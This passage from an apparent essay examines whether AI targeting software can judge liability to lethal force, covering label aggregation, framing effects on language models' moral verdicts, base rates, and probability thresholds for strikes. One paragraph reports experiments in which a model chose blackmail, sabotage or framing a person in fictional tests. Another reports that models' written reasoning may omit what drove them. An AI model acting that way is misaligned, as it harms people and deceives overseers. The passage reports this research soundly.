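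Using experts' judgments as the examples would not remove the problem. Military lawyers would answer the legal question instead of the moral one, and soldiers would mostly assume their own cause is just. Philosophers would disagree about the driver, the resident and the falling man, the cases where the ministry most needs help.

### When the labels split

Suppose 100 labellers consider the careful driver, and 60 call him liable. If the model trains on all 100 labels, its average loss, −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), is lowest when it gives "liable" a probability *p* of 0.6. That probability preserves the disagreement. If the designers replace the 100 labels with the majority's verdict before training, the best probability becomes 1 and the disagreement is lost. It is also lost to users if the model learns 0.6 but prints only the more likely answer. The system would then answer "liable" for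 every one of 1,000 such drivers. Its makers could truthfully report 100% agreement with the majority, and an officer who saw the answer would have no way to know that 40% of the labellers rejected it.

Preference training can have the same effect. If 60% of raters prefer the answer "liable", it scores higher than the alternative by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would always give that answer. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the model's starting behaviour. With the standard penalty, training multiplies the starting odds of "liable" by *e* to the power 0.41/β. If those odds are even and β = 0.1, the trained chatbot answers "liable" about 98% of the time.

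Some language models give nearly the same verdict every time they judge the same quarrel. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged 200 of the quarrels 15 times each, and the spread of their verdicts was measured on a scale from 0, for identical verdicts, to 1, for verdicts spread evenly over five categories. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen2.5 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. A model split 60 to 40 between two verdicts would score about 0.42, or roughly 0.36 at the study's sampling setting, which exaggerates a model's leanings. Many of the quarrels may have had an obvious culprit, so the low averages don't prove that the verdicts concealed disagreement among people. But someone who gets ten identical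 answers from GPT-4.1 to the same question has learned little about whether people agree.

### How language models judge

van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which language models' moral judgments aligned closely with people's. Researchers have tended to ask each question in only one form, however, and the answers often change when the form does. In their main experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite 2,939 posts while keeping the underlying conflict the same. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is close to the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases without any edit. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

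The instructions mattered even more. Two structured ways of asking for a verdict produced the same answer only 67.6% of the time. With a third format, in which the model saw the story and no instructions, all three agreed in only 35.7% of cases. Everyday quarrels are very different from air strikes, and simulations in which models choose targets are a closer comparison. Still, an intelligence file is also a story told from one point of view, and if verdicts on liability are as sensitive to wording as verdicts on quarrels, whether a person is killed could depend on how an analyst wrote the file.

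*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found a similar weakness in dilemmas such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. Many models changed their position when the researchers reworded the question without changing its content.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more impartial. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model for its own moral arguments. After the training, the model's answers changed less when the researchers reordered the material. But when they presented a dispute from each party's side in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Two armies could describe the same border clash to such a model and each be told that the other was to blame.

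Models may also lean towards doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it favours inaction rather than either outcome.

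Across 218 such pairs, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Larger models gave fewer double "no" answers than smaller ones in the same family. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. Asking a model to state a moral principle before it answered also reduced the share on average. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs. Lee and colleagues also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who used 13 pairs and found a stronger bias towards inaction in language models than in people. Many of the models in these studies are old, and since size seems to help, current ones may well do better.

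A double "no" isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks, as McMahan does, that the constraint against harming is stronger than the constraint against letting harm happen could have a principled reason to stay out of both situations in some of the pairs. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that action is morally better. Whether a bias towards inaction makes targeting software safer depends on the default. The bias should lead to fewer strikes if officers ask whether to launch them, but to more deaths if strikes are already scheduled and officers ask whether to cancel them.

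### Whether moral training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues studied how far moral training generalizes beyond its examples. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

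A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, achieved the same improvement. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Leaving out the final step, which rewrote each answer to bring it closer to the constitution, raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. By contrast, training directly on situations like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

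These experiments measured how Claude behaved, not whether it could tell who is liable, but they suggest that the ministry could improve its training set by including a reason with each label. In the 980 cases where McMahan's account and the culpability account agree, the label "liable" fits both. "Liable because he is to blame" fits only the culpability account, while "liable because he freely took a risk that now threatens her" fits McMahan's. Somebody would still have to decide which reasons are correct, but if the model learns from them, every case where someone is liable helps to separate the two accounts, not only the 20 where they disagree.

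Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier results can still hold, since a method can carry over to several tests and fail elsewhere. But good answers about muggers and careful drivers are weak evidence about how a model will judge a conscript in a war unlike any in its training. Reading the model's explanations may not resolve this uncertainty either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasons it does write may omit some of what produced its verdict.

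Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. It also says that the constitution is for its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. An army therefore couldn't assume that a specialised model had the values the constitution describes.

### The comparison with people

People who learn from examples face the same difficulty as the ministry's model. Two recruits can agree about every case in their training and then find on the battlefield that they disagree about conscripts. We don't conclude from this that humans can't learn to judge liability, so it would be unfair to conclude it about machines. Like people, language models also learn from explanations and arguments as well as verdicts.

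However, a thousand recruits will not all draw the same lesson. If 400 of them think that a deceived conscript is not liable, some may hesitate, object or refuse to fire. A thousand copies of one model, given the same file, will tend to make the same mistake about every such conscript. Once somebody notices the mistake, though, it is easier to correct in the copies, because the developers can retrain the model, while an army would have to persuade a thousand people.

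The comparison also sets a low standard, because many of the people surveyed would excuse a massacre or execute a reluctant conscript, and a model that learned perfectly from them would make the same judgments. The designers could train the model on the judgments of wiser people, but they would already need some view of liability to identify those people.

### Reporting the spread of views

A model could give the share of labellers who hold each view instead of a single verdict. For the careful driver, the output might be that 60% of the labellers called him liable, most of them because he chose to take a risk, and that the rest thought he had done nothing wrong. The model could also give separate figures for the public, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers. The officer would then know that he was relying on a disputed moral view, and a court could later see what he had known.

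Lee and colleagues used a simple method that could help to find the disputed cases. They had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and defenders of three other ethical theories, and kept only the 218 of 657 scenarios where at least two of these characters consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The share of double "no" answers averaged about 30% on those scenarios and 12% on the rest, so the method did pick out cases that the tested models handled differently. But Lee and colleagues caution that the characters do not authoritatively represent their traditions. A model playing these roles could also miss an objection that a real philosopher would raise.

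If 60% of labellers call a man liable, that measures their agreement, not the chance that he is liable, just as a massacre is not half permissible because half the respondents would excuse it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of what people would say can reproduce their prejudices. The officer must also either strike or not, so he needs a further principle for acting under moral uncertainty.

A single percentage can also mix disagreement about morality with disagreement about the facts. Sixty of 100 labellers may call a man liable because they think he is carrying a rifle, while the other 40 think it is a shovel. Or all 100 may see a rifle but disagree about whether a deceived conscript is liable. A better photograph could settle only the first disagreement, so the designers should ask each labeller what the man is holding before asking whether he is liable.

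## What evidence can show about one person

Even if an army had settled every moral question about liability, it would still need facts about the particular man it meant to kill. Lazar lists what soldiers would need to know to tell which enemies are responsible enough to be liable: each enemy's personal history, the context of his decision to fight, his connection to a particular threat, his capacity for responsible agency, his beliefs and intentions, and whether the soldiers' own cause is just. He thinks soldiers in close combat can rarely learn more than appearances show, and that pilots and gunners know even less because they aim at coordinates rather than individuals. Surveillance software can follow one man for weeks and combine film of him with his records and messages, which removes part of this difficulty. But it helps with some items on the list much more than with others.

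### What surveillance could reveal about a conscript

Suppose the defenders have a drone above the sleeping conscript's barracks, a stolen copy of his army's personnel files and access to his phone. The files could give much of his personal history, such as his age, schooling, unit and date of call-up, though they may be out of date or describe another man with the same name. The defenders could also look up the penalty for desertion, and his messages might mention threats against his family. This evidence would show how much pressure he was under, but not whether he would have volunteered without it.

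Sensors are most useful for connecting a person to a threat. A drone can film a man loading a howitzer, and intercepted radio traffic can reveal who ordered him to fire. But film of the conscript asleep in his barracks won't show whether he fires at the defenders or cooks for the men who do. Lazar adds other doubtful cases: reservists who have not reached the front, a company on its way home, and military lawyers, whose job is partly to restrain the rest of the military.

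Responsible agency requires some self-control and the ability to choose rationally. The conscript's age and medical records are evidence of whether he has these, but they may not show that he has become psychotic since the records were made.

A soldier's messages are the best evidence of what he believes, though he may be writing to satisfy a censor or reassure his mother. Even if he sincerely believes the war is just, the defenders must still judge whether he is to blame for believing it. Suppose his instructors taught him that soldiers may fight whether or not their side's cause is just, and most people he knows agree. Lazar argues that it is hard to call him negligent for not investigating the cause, since he would encounter the opposite view only in philosophy departments.

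Even professionals find it difficult to read intentions from someone's movements. Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, cites an experiment in which police officers were no better than psychology students at detecting a concealed weapon on a man walking into a courthouse. Experienced officers were more likely to say he had one, whether or not he did. Page adds that being watched can make innocent people look suspicious, because someone who sees that an armed officer regards him as a threat may fidget or answer nervously. People who hear a drone overhead may also behave oddly.

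Surveillance of the conscript cannot establish whether the war against him is just. Some of the evidence doesn't exist when the war starts, because whether a war is proportionate depends partly on how many people it will kill.

The items on the list also depend on one another. Lazar points out that an enemy's responsibility for the threat she poses may depend on what she knows about *my* responsibility for the threat I pose. To judge the conscript, the defenders would therefore need to know what he could have found out about them. A higher bar for liability makes this harder, because the defenders have to spare more people and need more information about each.

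### Whether evidence can make someone liable

Evidence about a person is always incomplete, so it will sometimes point to the wrong person. On most accounts of liability, that person still has a right not to be harmed. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen (2016) argues in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* that the person can lose this right.

He begins his argument with a version of the mistaken resident case that he calls Mistaken Attacker. The police have warned the resident, Annie, about the murderer, and she attacks his innocent twin, Vince. "Objectivists", who think liability depends on the facts, hold that she violates Vince's rights, although her mistake may excuse her.

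In a second case, Uncertain Rescue, Annie has evidence that Vince is about to detonate a bomb that will kill at least 100 innocent people. She can stop him in three ways. Option A kills only Vince, B kills Vince and five of the innocents, and C kills Vince and 95 of them. She knows how to do B, but she can't tell which of the other two options is A and which is C, and she has no time to find out. If she picks one of those two at random, the expected number of innocent deaths is 47.5. Clearly she ought to choose B, even though she knows that A would be better. The rest of the argument can be set out in steps:

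1. Annie ought to choose B, so what people ought to do depends on their evidence rather than on the facts.
2. On her evidence in Mistaken Attacker, Annie may attack Vince.
3. If she may attack him then, other things being equal, she doesn't wrong him or breach any duty to him.
4. If Vince had a right that she not attack him, she would have a duty not to.
5. Therefore he has no such right against her, which means that he is liable.

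Rivera López and Venezia (2023), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reject the argument and hold that liability depends on the facts, though they consider whether permissibility might depend on evidence in some contexts. Step 3 looks doubtful, because in Uncertain Rescue Annie permissibly kills five people whom van der Vossen himself describes as not liable. He can reply that other things are not equal in that case, since the lives she saves outweigh the rights of the five. But the case shows that someone can act permissibly towards a person who keeps his rights. An objectivist can therefore accept that Annie should follow her evidence and deny that Vince loses any rights as a result.

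Helen Frowe argues that Annie's reasonable belief makes her attack permissible, but that Vince is not liable because he is not in fact a culpable attacker. Kimberly Ferzan's account, as McMahan describes it, is stricter and holds that harming someone who is not culpable is never justified self-defence, even if a blameless mistake excuses it. Van der Vossen argues against Frowe that Vince's right has no practical use if it gives Annie no duty. But the right could be useful afterwards, because it would explain why Annie owes Vince an apology and compensation. Uncertain Rescue makes a good case that evidence determines what Annie should do, but a much weaker one that her evidence can remove the rights of a man who has done nothing.

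On van der Vossen's final account, a defender may treat someone as liable if she is justified in believing that he is about to violate someone's rights or has culpably tried to. This makes Annie liable too, because Vince knows he is innocent and that she is about to violate his rights. So each may fight the other, and a neighbour who knows the truth may take Vince's side.

Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, instead holds that someone who poses a threat is liable only if posing it was wrong given the evidence he had. Like Barry and Christie's view, this would protect a deceived conscript and require a machine to judge what evidence he had.

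### When the machine's evidence is misleading

Suppose a fighter sells his phone to a baker. Software has tracked the phone to meetings and rocket launches for months, and it now recommends a strike on the baker. The officer has no reason to suspect a sale.

Objectivists hold that the baker is not liable, that the strike wrongs him even if nobody is to blame, and that his family has a claim to compensation. On van der Vossen's view, the baker is liable to the officer if the officer is justified in believing that he is about to launch another rocket. But he is not liable to an analyst at the next desk who has just learned about the sale. His wife, who watched him buy the phone, is permitted to shoot down the drone to save him. On this view, a database that marked the baker as "liable" would be wrong for some of its users.

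An army can't use this view to excuse careless work. In Mistaken Attacker, van der Vossen assumes that the faulty evidence is not Annie's fault, and an army that never checked whether phones change hands could not claim that about its own evidence. But he also thinks that the evidence people actually have counts, rather than all the evidence they could have obtained. An honest officer might therefore be justified in relying on a system that his superiors had built badly.

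Under this view, people can also benefit from concealment. Van der Vossen admits that killers who successfully hide evidence of their crimes would keep their right against defensive force. A disciplined armed group that left no digital trace could therefore keep its rights while the baker lost his. He replies that people can gain rights by wrongdoing, as when a man murders a woman and inherits her money. The comparison doesn't help much, because many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims.

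### Ninety per cent of one man, and ninety men in a hundred

Even van der Vossen doesn't think a high probability of liability is enough by itself to justify killing someone. Suppose Annie knows there is a 90% chance that Vince is liable, and that this justifies killing him. If success would be worth *V*, the expected value of killing him is 0.9*V*. Now suppose she faces 100 people and knows that 90 of them are about to kill five innocent people and the other ten are innocent, but she can't tell who is who. Killing one of the 100 at random also has an expected value of 0.9*V*, but van der Vossen thinks it is clearly unjustified. He concludes that expected value can't be the only test, though he doesn't explain why the two cases differ.

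*Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger 2019; the author now publishes as Renée Jorgensen) surveys several explanations that philosophers have suggested. Thomson held that evidence must have the right causal connection to the fact it supports. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher require that we would not have had the evidence if the belief had been false. A report from a witness who saw a man plant a bomb can meet both conditions even if such witnesses are wrong 10% of the time, because his action caused the report. The figure of 90 in 100 meets neither, since it would be the same if the person Annie picked were innocent.

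Software can produce either kind of evidence. A program that recognises a rifle in a man's hands is like the witness. If it instead gives him a 90% chance of being a fighter because 90% of men with his age, address and contacts turned out to be fighters, that is much closer to picking from the 100. An officer who sees only "90%" on a screen can't tell which kind of evidence he has.

The number of mistakes doesn't explain the difference, because an army that killed 1,000 people on either kind of evidence would kill about 100 innocent people. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* gives another reason to treat the two differently. Before harming someone, we need confidence that is *resilient*, meaning that little further information consistent with our evidence would reduce it below the required level. Learning that a man teaches at a school every day might sharply lower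 confidence based on his age and address, but it would hardly affect confidence based on clear film of him firing a mortar.

### Why most people the machine flags may be innocent

The figures that engineers report for a classifier, a program that sorts people or objects into categories, can also mislead an officer about how likely it is that a flagged man is liable. Suppose that 1% of the people in a city are liable to attack. This is the base rate. A classifier flags 90% of those who are liable (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of those who are not (its specificity). Of every 1,000 people, ten are liable, and it flags nine of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only about 15% of those it flags are liable:

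*P*(liable | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The makers could truthfully call the classifier 95% accurate, because it sorts about 950 of the 1,000 people correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

For 90% of flagged people to be liable, the designers would have to cut the rate of false alarms among people who are not liable from one in 20 to about one in 1,000. Alternatively, the army could use the classifier only where a larger share of people are liable. If half the people in a camp were liable, about 95% of those flagged by the original version would be liable. Page's conclusions about the police fit this pattern. She thinks a policy of letting officers shoot people who seem to be reaching for a gun is justifiable when the officers know a violent crime is in progress, but that the case for it is extremely weak in other encounters.

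A second test also helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If another classifier with the same error rates also flagged the man, the chance that he is liable would rise from 15% to about 77%. But if both classifiers rely on the same phone records, they may make the same mistake about the baker, and their agreement adds little evidence.

Nobody knows the base rate of liability. It depends on the disputed criterion, since McMahan would count many conscripts as liable whom the culpability account would not. An army can estimate how many people in a city belong to an armed group, but that is not the same as how many are liable.

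### Judging people by their group

Some people argue that a mistaken act of self-defence is more reasonable if the victim belongs to a group with a high crime rate. If evidence can make people liable, it seems such statistics could help remove their rights. Bolinger rejects the argument with four replies, each intended to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

Everyone belongs to countless groups with different crime rates. You belong to the group made up of yourself and 99 murderers, but this doesn't make you 99% likely to be a murderer. Before using a group's statistics to predict what someone will choose to do, we need a reason to think membership is connected to that choice. The connection could come from biology, self-selection or pressure to conform. Violent gangs recruit people willing to be violent and encourage them to act on it, but Bolinger finds no comparable connection for race.

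The second is that we usually learn very little even from a relevant group, because violence is rare. In 2015, men committed about 79% of violent crimes in the United States. Even if a different man had committed each of these crimes, only about 0.6% of American men would have been violent that year. That figure also measures whether a man was violent at any time in the year, not whether he is about to attack. And someone who has already considered a stranger's clothes, behaviour and surroundings may count the same evidence twice by adding a statistic about the stranger's group. Bolinger compares this to choosing a motorcycle from a fleet of ten vehicles, 90% of which are safe. If the other nine are minivans, the 90% figure is no reason to think that the motorcycle is safer than most.

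Third, relying on visible traits exposes the people who have them to an unfair risk. If many people treat a man's race and build as signs of danger, he is more likely to suffer from their mistakes in shops, in hotels and on the street. The more strongly a trait raises suspicion, the greater this risk. Bolinger expects the unfair risk to cancel out whatever the statistic adds to the case for harming him, though she doesn't offer a way to measure either.

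Bolinger's final reply is that a person shouldn't lose a right because of facts he can't control. This reply matters most for software, because a classifier with enough data could find a narrow group whose members really are likely to be dangerous, and its designers could test the prediction. The first two replies would then be much weaker, but a man would still have no control over being 24 years old and living on a certain street. Bolinger acknowledges that this reply fits poorly with the view that rights depend on other people's evidence, and that it gives some reason to prefer another view.

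She makes an exception for people who choose to wear a violent gang's insignia. The insignia is evidence that a man is dangerous, and wearing it also weakens his complaint against people who believe he is dangerous.

### Reasonable mistakes and public signals

*The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (Bolinger 2020) develops this idea into an account of when mistaken self-defense wrongs the person harmed. In one case, Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia down a dark alley and rushes at her, meaning only to scare her, and she shocks him with a stun gun. In another, Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source mistakenly tells a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin, and she shocks him when he comes to shake her hand. Both women have good evidence, but most people think that only Alishan has been wronged. An officer who orders a strike because a classifier has flagged someone is in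 much the same position as the dignitary. The officer is relying on a source that is usually right, and the target may have done nothing to create the suspicion.

Bolinger explains the difference by appealing to fairness. If everyone relied on their own judgment, people who cared least about hurting the innocent would be quickest to use force, and so would be safest. The risk of mistakes would fall mostly on groups that others distrust. A shared rule about which actions count as signals of attack would be fairer. Under this rule, a defender may use force that appears necessary and proportionate if the other person has given such a signal, she has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence, and she knows of nothing that undermines the signal. Everyone in the community must know about the signal, and they must normally be able to avoid giving it without undue hardship. Aiming a gun at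 someone meets both conditions.

Two harder cases show how the rule works. In the first, a man hurries after a lone woman in a parking garage because his car is next to hers, and she shocks him. Bolinger thinks her mistake is reasonable, because the man could easily have waited or taken another route. In the second, a woman at a cash machine knows that most muggings in the area happen at cash machines and that black men commit most of them. She shocks a black man who comes in from the rain and reaches for his wallet, which she takes for a gun. She wrongs him, since he could have avoided alarming her only by staying away from cash machines or not being black.

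*Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* (Holroyd and Picinali) describes experiments that make this case more realistic. Participants had to decide quickly whether to "shoot" men holding ambiguous objects, and mistakenly shot unarmed men more readily when the men were black. A likely explanation is that bias affected what they saw. The woman might therefore sincerely report seeing a gun, but her perception would be poor evidence of one. For this reason, Bolinger argues in *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017) that a rule permitting any mistake that fits the defender's evidence would be unjust in the United States.

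### Classifiers that rely on correlated traits

People who label images for a classifier can make the same error. If they mislabel phones as guns more often when black men are holding them, the classifier can learn to do so too, even if race is deleted from the data, because the mistaken labels remain.

Jorgensen sets three conditions for using a trait to predict crime. People must be able to control whether they have the trait, they must know that the authorities use it, and any unavoidable burdens must be outweighed by benefits to the people who bear them. She suspects that few uses of predictive algorithms in criminal law meet all three. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that tools for predicting reoffending can raise a person's score because of parental neglect, domestic violence or relatives' crimes, and that developers and users do not widely publicise these factors.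 Parental neglect fails Jorgensen's first condition, since people cannot control whether their parents neglect them.

A targeting classifier might use a man's age, district, contacts and changes of phone. He can't control his age, he may have to live where he does, and the war may have forced him to move and replace his phone. He can choose some of his contacts, but he can't know to avoid a cousin whom the army secretly suspects. The burdens condition is even harder to meet, because people in an enemy city gain little from the security of the army that watches them. Jorgensen's conditions concern how a state treats people under its own criminal law, so they may not all apply in war. But it would take a strong argument to show that an army can kill a man with weaker justification than a court needs to refuse him bail.

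An army could object that fighters would avoid any trait it made public. That is a problem if the trait is changing phones, but Bolinger suggests choosing signals that attackers have their own reasons to give. Someone who wants to fire a rocket still has to set up a launcher, even if he knows the army is using drones to look for one. Uniforms are also public signals, though a conscript can't easily refuse to wear one. The army could use correlated traits to decide where to look and require a signal of this kind before it attacked anyone. The extra scrutiny would still burden innocent people, but much less than a strike would.

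Bolinger's rule also requires the defender to make a reasonable effort to get better evidence, and a machine can often do more than a soldier can. A soldier ten metres from a man who pulls out a dark object may have a second to decide. If nobody else is in immediate danger, a drone can wait to see whether the object is a phone.

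## How sure a judge must be before harm is allowed

A drone can keep filming a man to find out whether the dark object in his hand is a phone, but its fuel may run low, or he may walk into a crowded market, before the officer in charge can tell. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the man is liable to harm. More footage might change that figure, but it wouldn't show whether 90% is enough to allow an attack. The legal rule on doubt sets no numerical threshold, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, which discusses the US military's manual on the law of war, accepts that it may be hard to say precisely how much doubt is too much.

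### A fixed bar or a weighing of reasons

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers two ways for people who believe in rights to decide whether killing is allowed when they are unsure. One is to set a fixed threshold, like the criminal standard of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". The other borrows from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, and weighs each reason for or against killing in proportion to the chance that it applies. Lazar concludes that the threshold faces insurmountable obstacles, and that decision theory is much more promising than people who believe in rights have assumed.

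Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, reports part of Lazar's argument against telling people to aim at whatever is objectively right, meaning right in light of all the facts. Someone who does the objectively right thing without knowing the facts is lucky, not skilful. Aiming at it can also lead to a worse choice, as van der Vossen's Uncertain Rescue case illustrates. Underwood uses a similar case of Derek Parfit's, in which 100 miners are trapped and rescuers can close one of three floodgates. The first is sure to save 90 miners. Of the other two, one would save all 100 and the other would save none, but the rescuers don't know which. They should close the first gate, even though they know that one of the others would be better. If they could act only when they were sufficiently likely to be doing the objectively right thing, they could never close the first gate, however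 low the required probability.

Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* raises another problem for rules that rely on a probability threshold. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. She would have to take a 5% chance of bad weather seriously, but she could divide it by wind speed and direction into ten possibilities, each below 1%, and ignore them all. Targeting software could go wrong in the same way. If there are 20 innocent explanations for a man's movements, each with a probability of 0.9%, a program that discarded everything below 1% would treat him as certainly liable, despite an 18% chance that he isn't.

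A defender of the criminal standard can reply that it applies to a single question, whether the man is liable, so there is nothing to subdivide. This seems right, but a fixed bar also stays the same however much is at stake. If the bar is 95%, nobody may shoot a man who is 90% likely to be about to blow up a full stadium.

Many philosophers who believe in rights distrust decision theory because it looks like a way of adding up good and bad consequences. Lazar answers that its numbers only measure how strongly the reasons support an act. They can reflect a much stronger reason against killing an innocent person than against failing to save one. They can also reflect a special reason each person has not to kill, so that nobody may murder one person to prevent two murders by others. He adds that engineers already build AI on probability and decision theory. He warns that unless somebody develops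 a version of decision theory that respects rights, future AI agents "will all be consequentialists", judging acts only by their outcomes.

### The simple formula

In its simplest form, the weighing also produces a threshold, but one that moves with the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a man is liable. Let *A* be how bad it would be to kill him if he is not liable, and *B* how bad it would be to hold back if he is. The expected cost of killing him is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of holding back is *pB*. The officer should therefore kill him only if

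(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

If *A* is ten times *B*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the officer whose software gives 90% should hold back. The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.99 if wrongly killing is 99 times as bad as the other mistake. Taken literally, William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer also gives about 0.91.

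The formula assumes that killing a liable man would certainly avert the threat and have no downside. If killing him had only a 50% chance of averting the threat, *B* would count for half as much and the threshold would rise to 0.95. The formula also treats liability as all or nothing, whereas on Bazargan's account the careful driver is liable to part of the harm. It leaves out the people nearby, whose deaths need a separate calculation. It also treats a 90% probability the same whether it comes from film of the man firing a mortar or from statistics about his street.

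Someone also has to choose *A* and *B*, and in war that is usually the army that wants to attack. If the army doubled its estimate of *B*, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.83 with no new evidence about the man.

*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) criticises leading states and scholars for letting the required certainty vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Under the formula, if *B* is four times *A*, perhaps because the man may be about to kill several soldiers, the threshold falls to 0.2. A soldier could then deliberately kill someone who is almost 80% likely to be a civilian. Haque argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe the person is a combatant, whatever the military advantage. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad a mistake would be and on the moral difference between killing and letting die. With rare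 exceptions, Haque would allow the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if there is conclusive reason to believe he is a combatant. A strike on a man asleep at home would normally have to meet that standard.

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would replace the minimum of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the person is more likely than not a combatant. This is easier to apply to a machine, since it is unclear whether a classifier believes anything. But a bar just above 50% would allow almost one wrongful killing for every correct one, so much depends on what the army must show beyond that minimum. Ferzan thinks Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die by using it again above the minimum. She adds that the difference deserves little weight anyway when soldiers have special duties to protect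 their comrades. This second objection is much weaker when a drone attacks a sleeping man who threatens no particular comrade.

Governments have tended to express the required certainty in words instead of numbers. As Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* explains, President Obama's policy required "near certainty" that an approved target was present. Donald Trump's first administration reportedly lowered this to "reasonable certainty", while requiring near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. The standard for targets concerns whether a particular man is in the house. The policy leaves implicit the earlier judgment that he is a terrorist, which is the judgment a system like Lavender would inform.

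### Whether a riskier killing is a worse one

The formula treats *A* as a constant, so killing someone who is not liable is equally bad however likely his innocence seemed. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that this is a mistake. In one of his cases, Allie, a demolition worker, hears on the radio that a sniper in her building is shooting people at a rally. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99% sure that he is the sniper, and she blows up the building. He was an innocent man holding a camera with a long lens. In another version, she has no telescope, the radio doesn't say where the shots are coming from, and she blows up the building even though she thinks there is only a 20% chance that he is the sniper. She violates the same right both times. Most people would blame her more in the second version, but Lazar thinks the killing itself is also a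 more serious wrong.

One of Lazar's reasons is that taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows more disrespect for that person. Suppose Allie demolishes a building for profit when there is an 80% chance that someone is inside. Her choice implies that she values avoiding an innocent death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 1%, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. Lazar also argues that people have an interest in security, which means not depending on luck to avoid wrongful harm. Someone who will kill at an 80% risk of error makes others depend on luck far more than someone who will kill only if the risk is as low as 1%.

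Critics can say that all this concerns how much to blame Allie. Lazar answers that if someone had secretly drugged her to make her reckless, she might not be to blame at all, yet her act would show the same disrespect. He also imagines a game of Russian roulette in which Allie fires a 1,000-chamber gun at a man. If the man survives, his complaint is surely stronger if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one, and Lazar sees no reason why that difference should disappear if he dies. Parfit, however, thought that the number of bullets makes no difference to how wrong such a killing is. A critic could also accept the survivor's complaint but say that endangering him is a separate wrong, which doesn't make the killing itself any worse.

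If Lazar is right, the threshold changes. He illustrates this with deliberately artificial numbers. Killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer was certain of his innocence and −50 if the killer was certain that he was liable, and the value changes linearly in between. If a man is 50% likely to be liable, killing him counts as −75 if he is innocent, so the expected disvalue is 0.5 × 75, or 37.5. A goal worth 40 would then justify killing him, but it wouldn't if killing an innocent person always counted as −100, because the expected disvalue would be 50. With the same numbers in the threshold formula and *B* set at 10, the threshold falls from 0.91 to about 0.85.

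This lower bar is partly meant to let Lazar avoid the practical pacifism of his responsibility dilemma, because it makes some killings of innocent people less wrong than others. Lazar (2015) uses the same view to argue that killing innocent civilians is almost always worse than killing innocent soldiers. It is riskier, because the attacker has much more reason to expect a civilian to be innocent.

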